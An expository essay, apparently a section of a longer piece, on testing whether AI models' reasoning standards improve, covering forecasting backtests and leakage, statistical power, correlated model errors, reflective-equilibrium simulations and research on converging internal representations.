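The cleanest test is to ask a system about future events and wait for the outcomes, which can take months. Developers who need faster results use backtesting instead, giving a system only what people knew on some past date and asking it to predict what happened next. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes many ways this can go wrong.

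The choice of questions can give away the answers. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a set of questions that were all resolved by 2025 could include this one only if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, had similar problems. They also trained a small language model from 2021, with no access to news, on questions that other researchers had generated from later news articles. It answered up to 80% of four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, probably because it had learned patterns in such questions rather than anything about the world.

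Search engines also leak later information into date-restricted results. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which only became famous during the pandemic.

The model's own memory is a bigger problem, because even a partial memory of the outcome can improve its score a lot. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models leakage as moving a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the true outcome. If the forecast would have had a Brier score of *b* without leakage, the leak lowers that score by *b* × *w*(2 − *w*). Suppose a model without leakage would have given 60% to an event that happened, for a score of 0.16. If a partial memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, the model gives 80% and scores 0.04, which is three quarters of the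 possible improvement. If forecasts without leakage average a score of 0.15, leaks of this size on only one question in eleven would improve the overall score by 0.01.

A comparison between versions A and B can be biased even if both share the same memory. A half-remembered outcome might show up as a strong hunch, and version A gives more weight to hunches. A leaky backtest could therefore give version A an advantage that would disappear on real forecasts, and wrongly suggest that intuition improves them.

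The usual check for leakage also fails. It compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, and treats a better score on the earlier events as a sign of memorised answers. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did better on the earlier half of the questions, by as much as 0.061, because models legitimately have more information about the period just after their cutoff than about later periods. Zhang and Stadie also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can never distinguish memorisation from this legitimate advantage, however many questions there are.

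The scoring can also reward the wrong thing. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions that are like coin flips and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips averages about 0.125, where lower is better. One who knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips averages about 0.10 and gets the better score. Overconfidence can also be rewarded. Someone who assumes that a particular party will win the next election, and answers every other question on that basis, has about an even chance of an excellent score. A developer who tries many standards and keeps the top scorer may therefore select the one that took the biggest risks.

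A new standard can also score well on a test because it was trained on that test. Metaculus describes a prompt that its researchers optimised to make the model's forecasts match the human crowd's. The optimised prompt matched the crowd better than the original did, but in a live tournament with about 350 questions it earned 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original.

Logical consistency can be checked even on questions that will not resolve for years, but only some checks track accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' probabilities fit together. For example, the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A should equal the probability of both. Models that broke this rule less had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites. Another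 check was whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one. On questions from news articles, models that broke that rule less tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of −0.36.

The researchers then built a forecaster that adjusted a model's probabilities to make them consistent with one another. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used in the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. Consistency is attractive in philosophy because people can check it without knowing the right answers, but a model can become more consistent without getting closer to the truth, as the experiment with moral arguments from novels also showed.

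### How many questions a test needs

Suppose version B's Brier score really is better by 0.01. That is a respectable gain, equal to half the gap between the best model and the superforecasters in October 2025. At the rate of improvement the Forecasting Research Institute measured then, models took about seven and a half months to improve that much. A forecaster would gain the same amount on average by saying 70% instead of 60% about events whose true chance is 70%. When such an event happens, the score improves by 0.07, and when it doesn't, the score gets worse by 0.13, so the average gain is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

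Luck on any one question is thus much larger than the gain. To reduce it, the developer gives both versions the same questions and subtracts one score from the other on each. Assume that these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.01, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good. The number of questions required is

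*n* = ((1.960 + 0.842) × 0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 1,770.

Here 1.960 comes from the 5% level in a two-sided test and 0.842 from the 80% power. Detecting a gain half as large would take four times as many questions. With only 200 questions, the developer would detect the true gain about 16% of the time. Worse, the measured gain would have to be at least 0.021 to reach significance, more than twice the true gain.

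The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and many are not. Suppose they come in batches of ten about the same election or war, and the differences within a batch have a correlation of 0.1. The required number of questions then grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 3,400. Real tests are often far smaller. The Metaculus review mentions a system whose builders tested it on 64 live market questions and admitted that this was too few to distinguish its performance from the market's.

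### Checks that make the marker informative

The developer should change only the standard between versions. In the early Metaculus bot tournaments, the choice of model mattered more than anything people built around it, so if the version with the new standard also gets a newer model or better search tools, the test will mostly measure the effect of those changes. Both versions should forecast the same questions on the same day from the same documents. If the documents include market prices, the developer should report how much more accurate each version's forecasts are than those prices.

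The questions should be unresolved when the versions answer them, and many should be ones on which intuition and simplicity favor different answers. If waiting for the outcomes is impossible, Zhang and Stadie suggest comparing the model with a similar one whose training data stops before any of them. If the tested model does 0.05 worse on events after its cutoff than on events before it, and the comparison model does 0.04 worse over the same two periods, leakage probably accounts for 0.01 of the tested model's decline and outdated legitimate knowledge for the rest. This works only if the two models' knowledge goes out of date at the same rate.

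A standard that wins should also be tested again on new questions. If a developer tests ten standards on 200 questions and none is better than the old one, the luckiest will still appear to gain about 0.016, assuming their errors are independent. The second round should cover a different period, so that one lucky forecast about an election can't decide both. It also helps to test copies of version A that have been trained on old forecasting questions without any change to their guidelines. If they improve as much as version B did, the new standard deserves no special credit for version B's improvement.

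The most valuable check is to test, as far as possible, whether a standard's success on one subject carries over to others. The developer can rank several standards on one subject and see whether the ranking holds on subjects that are less and less like it. One useful testing ground is Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, which Astral Codex Ten reports the Forecasting Research Institute is using. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what it causes. A standard that ranks first at predicting elections could be tested next on causal questions in Freeciv, and then on judging how plausible mathematical conjectures are before anyone has a proof. If the ranking doesn't hold across these subjects, there is little reason to extend it to ethics.

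A rough calculation shows why controlling for leakage, copying and better tools matters more than adding questions. A version that forecasts better by 0.01 passes the 1,770-question test 80% of the time, and one that is no better passes by luck 2.5% of the time, so a pass is 32 times as likely for the better forecaster. If, for illustration, 60% of real improvements in philosophical standards also improve forecasting by 0.01, and 30% of drifted standards do, then a pass is only about 1.9 times as likely after a real improvement as after drift. Even unlimited questions would raise that ratio no higher than 2. If the controls cut the 30% to 10%, the ratio would rise to about 4.8 with the same 1,770 questions.

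## Convergence: when agreement between reasoners is evidence

People can look for agreement between reasoners on any question, including whether breaking a promise to the dead wrongs anybody, whereas a forecasting test works only on questions that somebody will eventually be able to answer. The classic argument for treating agreement as evidence comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). He imagines several people measuring the speed of light, one from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, another from small shifts in the apparent positions of stars, and others with apparatus on Earth. Their results differ at first but converge as each improves his method. The natural explanation is that light has a speed and they are all measuring it.

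Peirce went on to define truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates will ultimately reach, but the argument assumes only that reasoners who have improved are more likely to agree than reasoners who have drifted.

For that to hold, the reasoners must start from different views, because if they agreed all along, there is no convergence to explain. They must also reach their views without copying, since a thousand people repeating one teacher add no evidence beyond what the teacher said. And they must not share a bias that would push them the same way regardless of the truth. Suppose version B and a competitor's model both come to favour simplicity over intuition. They may have been trained on the same philosophy papers, one may have been trained on the other's published answers, or raters at both companies may have liked tidy arguments.

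The strength of this evidence also depends on how many answers are possible. Suppose two reasoners are each right 60% of the time and err independently. Both are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time. If a question has ten possible answers and wrong reasoners pick among the nine wrong ones at random, two wrong reasoners pick the same answer only a ninth of the time, so when the two agree they are right about 95% of the time. Many philosophical questions are yes-or-no questions, on which two wrong reasoners always agree, and the figure drops to 69%.

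One agreement is also easy to count many times. If the competitor's model adopts version B's weighting, it will probably give version B's answer to most of the 46 questions on which versions A and B differ. Those matches all follow from one agreement about simplicity.

### Would careful reasoners agree anyway?

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether people who follow the method of reflective equilibrium from different starting points would end up with the same views. Until recently nobody had a version of the method precise enough to test. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, supplied one that runs on a computer. An agent starts with a set of sentences it accepts, its commitments, and looks for a theory, meaning a set of principles that implies them. It scores each combination of commitments *C* and theory *T* by

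*Z* = *α*ₐ × account + *α*ₛ × systematicity + *α*_f × faithfulness.

Account measures how well the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is high when a few principles imply a lot, and faithfulness is high when the agent has kept most of its initial commitments. The agent picks the best theory for its current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats until neither changes. The three weights *α* add up to one and together form a simple reasoning standard. Version B, for example, would have a larger *α*ₛ than version A.

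The main example has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. An agent that begins by accepting 3, 4 and 5 adopts sentence 1 as its only principle. An agent that also accepts 2, which contradicts 4, gives up 2 and reaches the same result. An agent that accepts 3, 4, 5 and 7 but rejects 6 also ends with sentence 1 as its only principle. An agent that accepts everything from 3 to 7 has two equally good theories, because sentences 1 and 2 each cover three of its five commitments, and it chooses between them at random. Two agents with identical starting points and standards could therefore finish with principles that contradict each other.

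Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, ran this model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, with two random starting points for each. In 2,444 of these pairs, both starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium, in which the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else. Only 648 of those pairs, or 27%, reached the same one. But reflection did bring views closer, raising the share of pairs whose commitments could be combined without contradiction from 7% to 31%. However, 17% of the pairs that started out compatible ended up incompatible.

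A second set of simulations tried every possible starting point on each of 30 sets of arguments. In a typical set, about 870 starting points reached a full equilibrium, but they led to only 22 different equilibria. This counts against the complaint that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. Yet for every sentence in every set, some equilibrium included it and another included its negation.

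These results can serve as a rough null model for convergence. Freivogel's sentences are symbols without content, linked by random arguments, so the agents have no further truth to find and any agreement comes from the method itself. Freivogel attributes this agreement mainly to systematicity, which leaves fewer theories worth considering. Compatible endings became more common in extra runs that gave systematicity more weight. This weakens any argument from convergence for version B, because models that adopted its preference for simplicity would probably agree with each other more than models using version A's standard, even on questions that have no right answer.

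Agreement is rarer still when agents meet cases one at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models an agent's principle as a typical case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When the principle conflicts with an intuition about a new case, the agent can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, change the typical case or move the limit. Ten agents with different starting principles reached nearly ten different equilibria. Agents with the same starting principle also tended to split up, especially when they had more intuitions, because every conflict is another chance to choose differently. They tended to stay together only when they also shared a strategy for resolving conflicts, a ranking of which features matter, and the order in which they met the cases.

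Baumgaertner and Lassiter doubt that real communities share that much, and suspect that people reach agreement by influencing each other. Judges follow precedent, and a philosophy teacher may tell students which analysis of a thought experiment most people accept. These practices may suit a legal system or a seminar, but they break the rule against copying. The simulations also suggest that a failure to converge is weak evidence against improvement, since small early choices can lead careful reasoners to diverge.

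### Models that make the same mistakes

AI models look like a promising source of independent opinions because many companies build them and anyone can question them separately. Researchers can measure how independent they are using questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of multiple-choice answers. One, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the other, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions.

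They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on many right answers. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the models actually agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

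Some of the excess would occur without a common background, because some wrong answers tempt even people who have never met. But pairs of models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed on errors more than other pairs did. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. So the most accurate models may be the least likely to give a developer an independent second opinion.

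Suppose two models would agree 90% of the time if both were tracking the truth, and 60% of the time if both were wrong, as on Helm. Their agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises confidence that both are tracking the truth from 50% to 60%. If wrong models picked their answers at random, the ratio would be 2.7 and the confidence 73%. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models always agree, so agreement would rule out one being right and the other wrong, but would not favour both being right over both being wrong.

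Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company to judge the others, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct, and underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had missed. If graders mostly rewarded conclusions they agreed with, the plan in which each AI grades its successor's philosophy would have the same problem, and the successor would lose marks where it had improved on its grader.

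### How many independent reasoners is a panel worth?

If agreement between two models counts for little, a developer might ask thirty. The standard way to work out what the extra models add comes from survey statistics. Suppose *N* reasoners each estimate a number, the error of each has variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The average of their estimates has error variance *σ*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*. The average of *M* independent estimates would have error variance *σ*²/*M*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent reasoners:

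*M* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

However large *N* gets, *M* never exceeds 1/*r*.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, measured *r* on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. Fifteen small and medium-sized models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions, and the researchers scored each answer by how many powers of ten it was off. Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, and those of two answers from different models at 0.591. The table shows the formula's results for both correlations, and for a correlation of 0.2 as a comparison.

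| Number of answers | Worth if *r* = 0.2 | Worth if *r* = 0.591 (different models) | Worth if *r* = 0.906 (same model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.49 | 1.08 |
| 30 | 4.41 | 1.65 | 1.10 |
| Unlimited | 5.00 | 1.69 | 1.10 |

Thirty answers from different models are thus worth about 1.65 independent ones, and the first five provide most of the benefit. In practice, using a team of thirty copies of one model instead of a single copy reduced error by a median of 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%.

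The formula leaves out any bias that affects every question alike, so even 1.65 may be an overestimate. All fifteen models guessed too high on average, and averaging their guesses did not remove that bias. A shared reward for pleasing raters could also bias every model in the same direction, and a developer would not detect this by checking how well the models agreed.

Fortuna and Bertalanič can't say why the models err on the same questions. The models may have learned from similar text, or the questions may mislead anybody. Errors in the answer key explain little of the overlap. The models they tested were also small. Nobody knows what *r* would be for moral philosophy, where there is no answer key to measure errors against.

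Large panels do no better at classification than at estimation. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models three tasks of everyday inference, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When each judge was scored only as right or wrong, the panel was worth about two independent votes. The panel matched the spread of opinion among the many people who had answered the same questions about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. Li, Yu and Li estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would never raise this above four.

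Choosing the judges better helps somewhat. In panels of five or seven, Li and colleagues replaced at most two of the most accurate models, which had been duplicating each other, with models that ranked 15th or lower for accuracy. The models removed had ranked in the top six, yet the new panels were more diverse and slightly more accurate.

To choose such a panel, a developer needs to know which models are likely to fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether the way models write can predict this. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by storing two models' answers together. The program saves more space when the two texts share habits of phrasing and structure. They then corrected for the mix of characters each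 model used and checked whether the remaining differences predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

The more two models' writing differed in this way, the fewer wrong answers they shared, though the effect was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for the models' capability and how similar their answers were in meaning. The direction was the same on all ten benchmarks. Similarity in meaning alone predicted almost nothing, so two models that express different opinions may still fail on the same questions. Tieman and Markou corrected for wrong answers that models in general tend to choose, so misleading questions are a less likely explanation for their result than for Kim and colleagues'. However, they measured differences in output and had no direct information about training data. Even the pairs that differed most shared more errors than expected by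 chance.

### Newcomb's problem and the most capable models

Unlike these studies, *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) covers philosophical questions on which experts disagree. Some of its questions have uncontroversial answers and test how well a model understands decision theory. Others ask for the model's attitude on points that divide the experts, chiefly whether to take only the closed box or both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is good news about what the predictor put inside. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already there.

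Attitudes varied widely between models, but models that scored better on the first kind of question leaned more towards the evidential theory. The models are long out of date, and the result is interesting mainly because it is hard to interpret. If understanding decision theory better leads model after model to the same view, that looks like the convergence Peirce described. Simple deference to professional opinion can't explain it, because more philosophers in the PhilPapers surveys favour taking both boxes than taking one.

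Shared training could produce the same pattern. Philosophers write only some of what is published about Newcomb's problem, and if the rest favours taking one box, a more capable model may just have absorbed more of it. Accurate models also tend to share more of their errors, so they would seem to be converging even on a mistaken view. Since both explanations predict a correlation with capability, a developer has to find something else that would distinguish them.

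One test is whether an answer changes when the reasons for it change. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right with probability *p*. Under evidential decision theory, taking only the closed box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The first is larger only if *p* is above 0.5005. A model that applies the theory should therefore take one box when the predictor is right 60% of the time and both when it is right 50% of the time, even if the story has submarines and sealed orders instead of boxes and money. A model that has only learned that clever people take one box may still take one box at 50%. Passing this test would show that the model understands the theory it favours, but not that the theory is correct, because a causal decision theorist can do the same sums.

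Developers could also train models on text that excludes all discussion of Newcomb's problem but keeps the probability theory and the general discussion of choice. If capable models still leaned towards the evidential theory, they could not have copied that leaning from the debate, though they might have picked it up from related writing on topics such as promises or cooperation.

### Could good reasoning lead to several places?

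Bentham's Bulldog makes the strongest case for trusting convergence in AI philosophy, and suggests training several AIs to evaluate philosophy and comparing the conclusions each line of development reaches. If the AIs are getting at the truth, they should converge. If they converge on only some subjects, people could trust them on those and withhold judgement on the rest. The essay also applies the idea to different methods of developing the AIs. If AIs graded by human philosophers, AIs chosen for their record on checkable questions, and AIs that became good at philosophy as a by-product of general intelligence all gave similar answers, their agreement would be evidence that they were tracking the truth.

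Agreement between methods is more convincing than agreement within one method, because different methods can fail for different reasons. A flaw in the taste of human graders would not directly affect an AI chosen for the accuracy of its forecasts. But if all the AIs were developed from the same original model, they would share its biases whichever method was used.

The essay considers the worry that an AI without feelings might not see why pain is bad. It replies that AIs trained on human data will probably pick up many human intuitions. That is a fair reply, but this shared source makes the AIs' agreement less informative. If ten models all condemn pointless suffering because they learned to from human writing, their agreement is little more evidence than one model's judgment would be. This matters less if the inquiry aims to find what people would endorse on reflection, though biases the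 models acquired from their developers' rewards would still weaken the evidence.

Bentham's Bulldog also raises the objection that equally good philosophy might lead to different conclusions. Perhaps an ideal follower of Kant, who judges acts by principles of duty, reasons neither better nor worse than an ideal utilitarian, who judges them by their effects on everyone's welfare. Greater competence would then lead different AIs to different conclusions. He answers that someone competent enough in biology can see that evolution is true, and that someone competent enough in philosophy can presumably see that some moral theories are true. He adds that people already know substantive things that they could not have learned from consistency alone.

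The comparison with biology assumes what is in doubt. Fossils and genes would lead any competent biologist towards evolution, whatever their starting view, but it is not clear that anything would similarly bring Kantians and utilitarians to agree. The simulations show that a demanding method can discard most starting views and still leave about twenty. The point about existing knowledge is better, but it supports convergence mainly on claims that hardly anyone disputes.

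If there are several stable views, convergence and its absence are both harder to interpret. Models may all have improved and still settle on different views, or they may settle on the same view because their developers all happened to start them near it. The second possibility is more dangerous, because agreement gives nobody a reason to look at the alternatives.

### Testing an agreement

The best test is to vary the models' training data. A developer could train several small models on texts that overlap as little as possible, for example from different languages and philosophical traditions, and let each revise its own guidelines. If they all came to prefer simplicity to intuition, shared training data would be a poor explanation for their agreement. This is expensive, and the models may be too weak to do philosophy. A cheaper substitute is to pick existing models that share few errors.

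Starting views also need to vary, and instructions alone may not achieve this. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) reports on 120 simulated policy debates in which language-model evaluators tended to settle on the same option whatever values they were told to represent. Using a different small model for each set of values cut the concentration of first choices from 70.9% to 46.1% in a scenario about child welfare. A developer who tells one copy of version A to argue as a Kantian and another as a utilitarian may therefore get two copies that still reason the same way. Training the copies towards opposed views before they begin to reflect should work better, if the developer first confirms that their verdicts differ.

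As a control, the developer could also invent a body of claims and arguments with no correct resolution, much like Freivogel's, and run the same procedure on it to see how often the models settle on the same position. If they agree on 50% of the invented questions and 55% of the questions about ethics, most of their agreement about ethics can be explained without moral truth.

The models must work separately until each has recorded its answer. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of a model read each other's estimates and revise them over three rounds, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the copies' shared error hardly changed. Accuracy improved slightly, but it improved at least as much when each copy revised its answer alone. A developer who saw only the final round would have seen strong agreement. Copying can also happen between generations. Once version B's essays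 are on the internet, other companies' models may train on them, so agreement with later models is weaker evidence than agreement with models whose training ended before the essays appeared.

Finally, the developer should measure how often the models share errors on checkable questions, choosing ones as close to philosophy as possible, such as hard forecasts, flawed proofs and arguments with a hidden fallacy. Suppose eight models from different companies revise their guidelines separately and all come to prefer simplicity. If the models were independent and each result had a likelihood ratio of 2, together the results would multiply the odds of improvement by 2⁸ = 256. If the models' errors on the checkable questions correlate at 0.5, the eight count as only 8/(1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent reasoners, and their agreement multiplies the odds by about 2^1.8, or 3.4. This is only a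 rough guide, because the formula is meant for averaging estimates, not multiplying odds, and errors in ethics may be more closely correlated than errors in forecasting. Still, a developer who had never measured the correlation would have no reason to doubt the figure of 256, which is plainly wrong.

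## Whether AI models' internal representations converge, and what that would show

Agreement between two models' answers is weak evidence on its own that they are right, because both may make the same mistakes. Some researchers compare models' internal representations instead, and have found that models trained on very different data, such as pictures and text, organise some information in similar ways. There is little evidence for most of the steps needed to infer from this that models are converging on an accurate picture of the world and, perhaps, on good standards of reasoning.

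### What it means for two representations to be similar

Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a list of numbers, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. DINOv2-base, a model trained on images, uses lists of 768 numbers, while the language model OpenLLaMA 3B uses lists of 3,200. Comparing the lists number by number makes no sense, because the fifth number in one doesn't correspond to the fifth in the other.

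But researchers can treat each list of numbers as a point in space and measure the distances between the points. Two representations are similar to the extent that they place the same items close together. To compare an image model with a language model, researchers give pictures to the image model and their captions to the language model.

The main measure in this debate is mutual *k*-nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, researchers find the *k* items closest to it in each of two models, count how many appear in both sets, and divide by *k*. The overlap is the average over all items, so it is 1 if every item has the same neighbours in both models and 0 if no item has any neighbours in common.

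| Item | Position in image model | Position in language model | Two nearest, image model | Two nearest, language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0 | 0 | husky, poodle | husky, poodle | 2 |
| Husky | 1 | 5 | wolf, poodle | poodle, cat | 1 |
| Poodle | 4 | 6 | cat, husky | husky, cat | 2 |
| Cat | 6 | 8 | poodle, sofa | poodle, husky | 1 |
| Sofa | 10 | 20 | cat, poodle | cat, poodle | 2 |

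The models share 8 neighbours out of 10, so the overlap is 0.8. Neighbours picked at random would give 0.5 on average, because each item has only four possible neighbours. In general, the average overlap by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *n* items. With *k* = 1 the overlap falls to 0.6, because the husky and the poodle each have a different closest neighbour in the two models. The measure also ignores distance. The cat is the sofa's closest neighbour in both models, although the distance between them is 4 in one and 12 in the other. Researchers have since argued about chance overlap, the choice of *k* and the neglect of distance.

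### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and the models are supposedly recovering the world that casts them.

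Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for just a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks can express more representations, so the best one is more likely to be among them. And networks tend to fit their data in simple ways, which rules out many complicated alternatives.

They also prove a result about an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and neither loses any information. The result applies to networks that learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. In the ideal case, such a network makes the similarity of two observations equal, up to a constant, to the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than chance would predict. If rain and umbrellas occur together four times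 as often as chance predicts, their similarity is log 4, up to that constant. The ratio is the same for pictures and captions, so an image model and a language model would end up with the same pattern of similarities.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. They then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, measuring how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models shared (*k* = 10). Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with much still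 unexplained.

### Similarity that comes from size

Large models may look more alike just because they are large. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways this can happen. One is width, which is how many numbers a model uses to represent each item. When width is large relative to the number of items compared, unrelated representations match to some extent by chance. This strongly affects measures that use all the pairwise similarities at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), whose chance level grows roughly in proportion to width divided by the number of items. In these tests, the width of the widest models was eight times the number of items compared. Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem because its chance level doesn't depend on width.

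The other is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model give 288 pairs, while a 24-layer model and an 80-layer model give 1,920. By chance alone, the highest of 1,920 scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 288.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a permutation test, which supplies a null model by breaking the link between pictures and captions.

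1. Score every pair of layers with the captions correctly matched to the pictures, and keep the highest score, *s*.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture is paired with a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer. Score every pair of layers again and keep the highest score.
3. Repeat this with, for example, 200 different shuffles.
4. Put all 201 scores in order, including the real one, and take the 191st as the threshold *τ*. About 95% of the scores are no higher than this.
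5. Report (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or zero if *s* is below *τ*.

Shuffling leaves the width, the depth and the number of items unchanged, so the shuffled scores show how much apparent similarity these three factors alone produce. Suppose a small language model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.42. Both calibrated scores are about 0.14, so the apparent gain from size disappears.

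Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data as Huh and colleagues. CKA scores correlated with the language model's capability at 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are near each other but not on the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the original claim. The original claim implies this one, since models with the same layout would also have the same neighbours.

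The correction may remove too much. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the threshold for a maximum over layers rises with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses, so the correction can erase a real trend along with a spurious one. For one family of language models, calibration changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and the drop could be predicted from features of single models, without measuring how well any two agreed. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, calibration did not reverse the trend. Gröger and colleagues have therefore not ruled out convergence of the overall layout, though it remains unproven.

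### A finer question

In a small collection of pictures, two models may have the same nearest neighbours for an item because the collection contains no closer matches. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore kept the 1,024 test items but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, first a million Wikipedia items and then 15 million from the wider web. The overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with *k* = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with *k* = 1.

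Koepke and colleagues point out that part of this fall occurs because the test gets harder as the collection grows. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1% of the collection, and two models can agree on those by recognising that a picture shows a car. Ten out of 15 million are less than one in a million. To agree on those, the models also have to agree on which cars are most alike, but the image model's nearest neighbours may be cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's may be captions that name the same make. When Koepke and colleagues let *k* grow with the collection, so that it always covered the closest 1%, the overlap stayed stable. Shi and colleagues likewise attribute the fall at least partly to the fact that a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger collection.

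The harder question doesn't fully explain the weak agreement between language and vision models, because two models of the same kind still agree on it. When Koepke and colleagues compared one language model with another, or one vision model with another, the overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. So models of each kind share a fine structure, but that structure differs between the two kinds. On a separate set of photographs, longer captions improved agreement between language and vision models only up to 100 to 250 words, and agreement remained well below the level between two vision models.

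Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether the original trend had continued in newer ones. It hadn't on reasoning benchmarks, such as mathematics problems and science questions, where newer models scored higher without becoming correspondingly more similar to vision models. The trend did partly continue on tests closer to plain text prediction. If better reasoning meant representing the world more as vision models do, one would expect the trend to be clearest on the reasoning benchmarks.

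### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues' contrast between local and global agreement mixes up two differences. Neighbour overlap is local, but it also ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. You, Jang and colleagues therefore built a global measure that ignores exact distances, using the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In the example above, both models' trees run from wolf to husky to poodle to cat to sofa, so the trees match perfectly although the distances do not.

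Across 204 pairs of models, tree overlap rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, even after calibration, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. At a moderately strict setting, only 5.8% of the local agreement and 5.5% of the global agreement remained. Some loss was inevitable, because a 1% difference in length removes about 63% of a link's credit at that setting. The more informative result is that the tendency for larger models to agree more also weakened as the length requirement became stricter.

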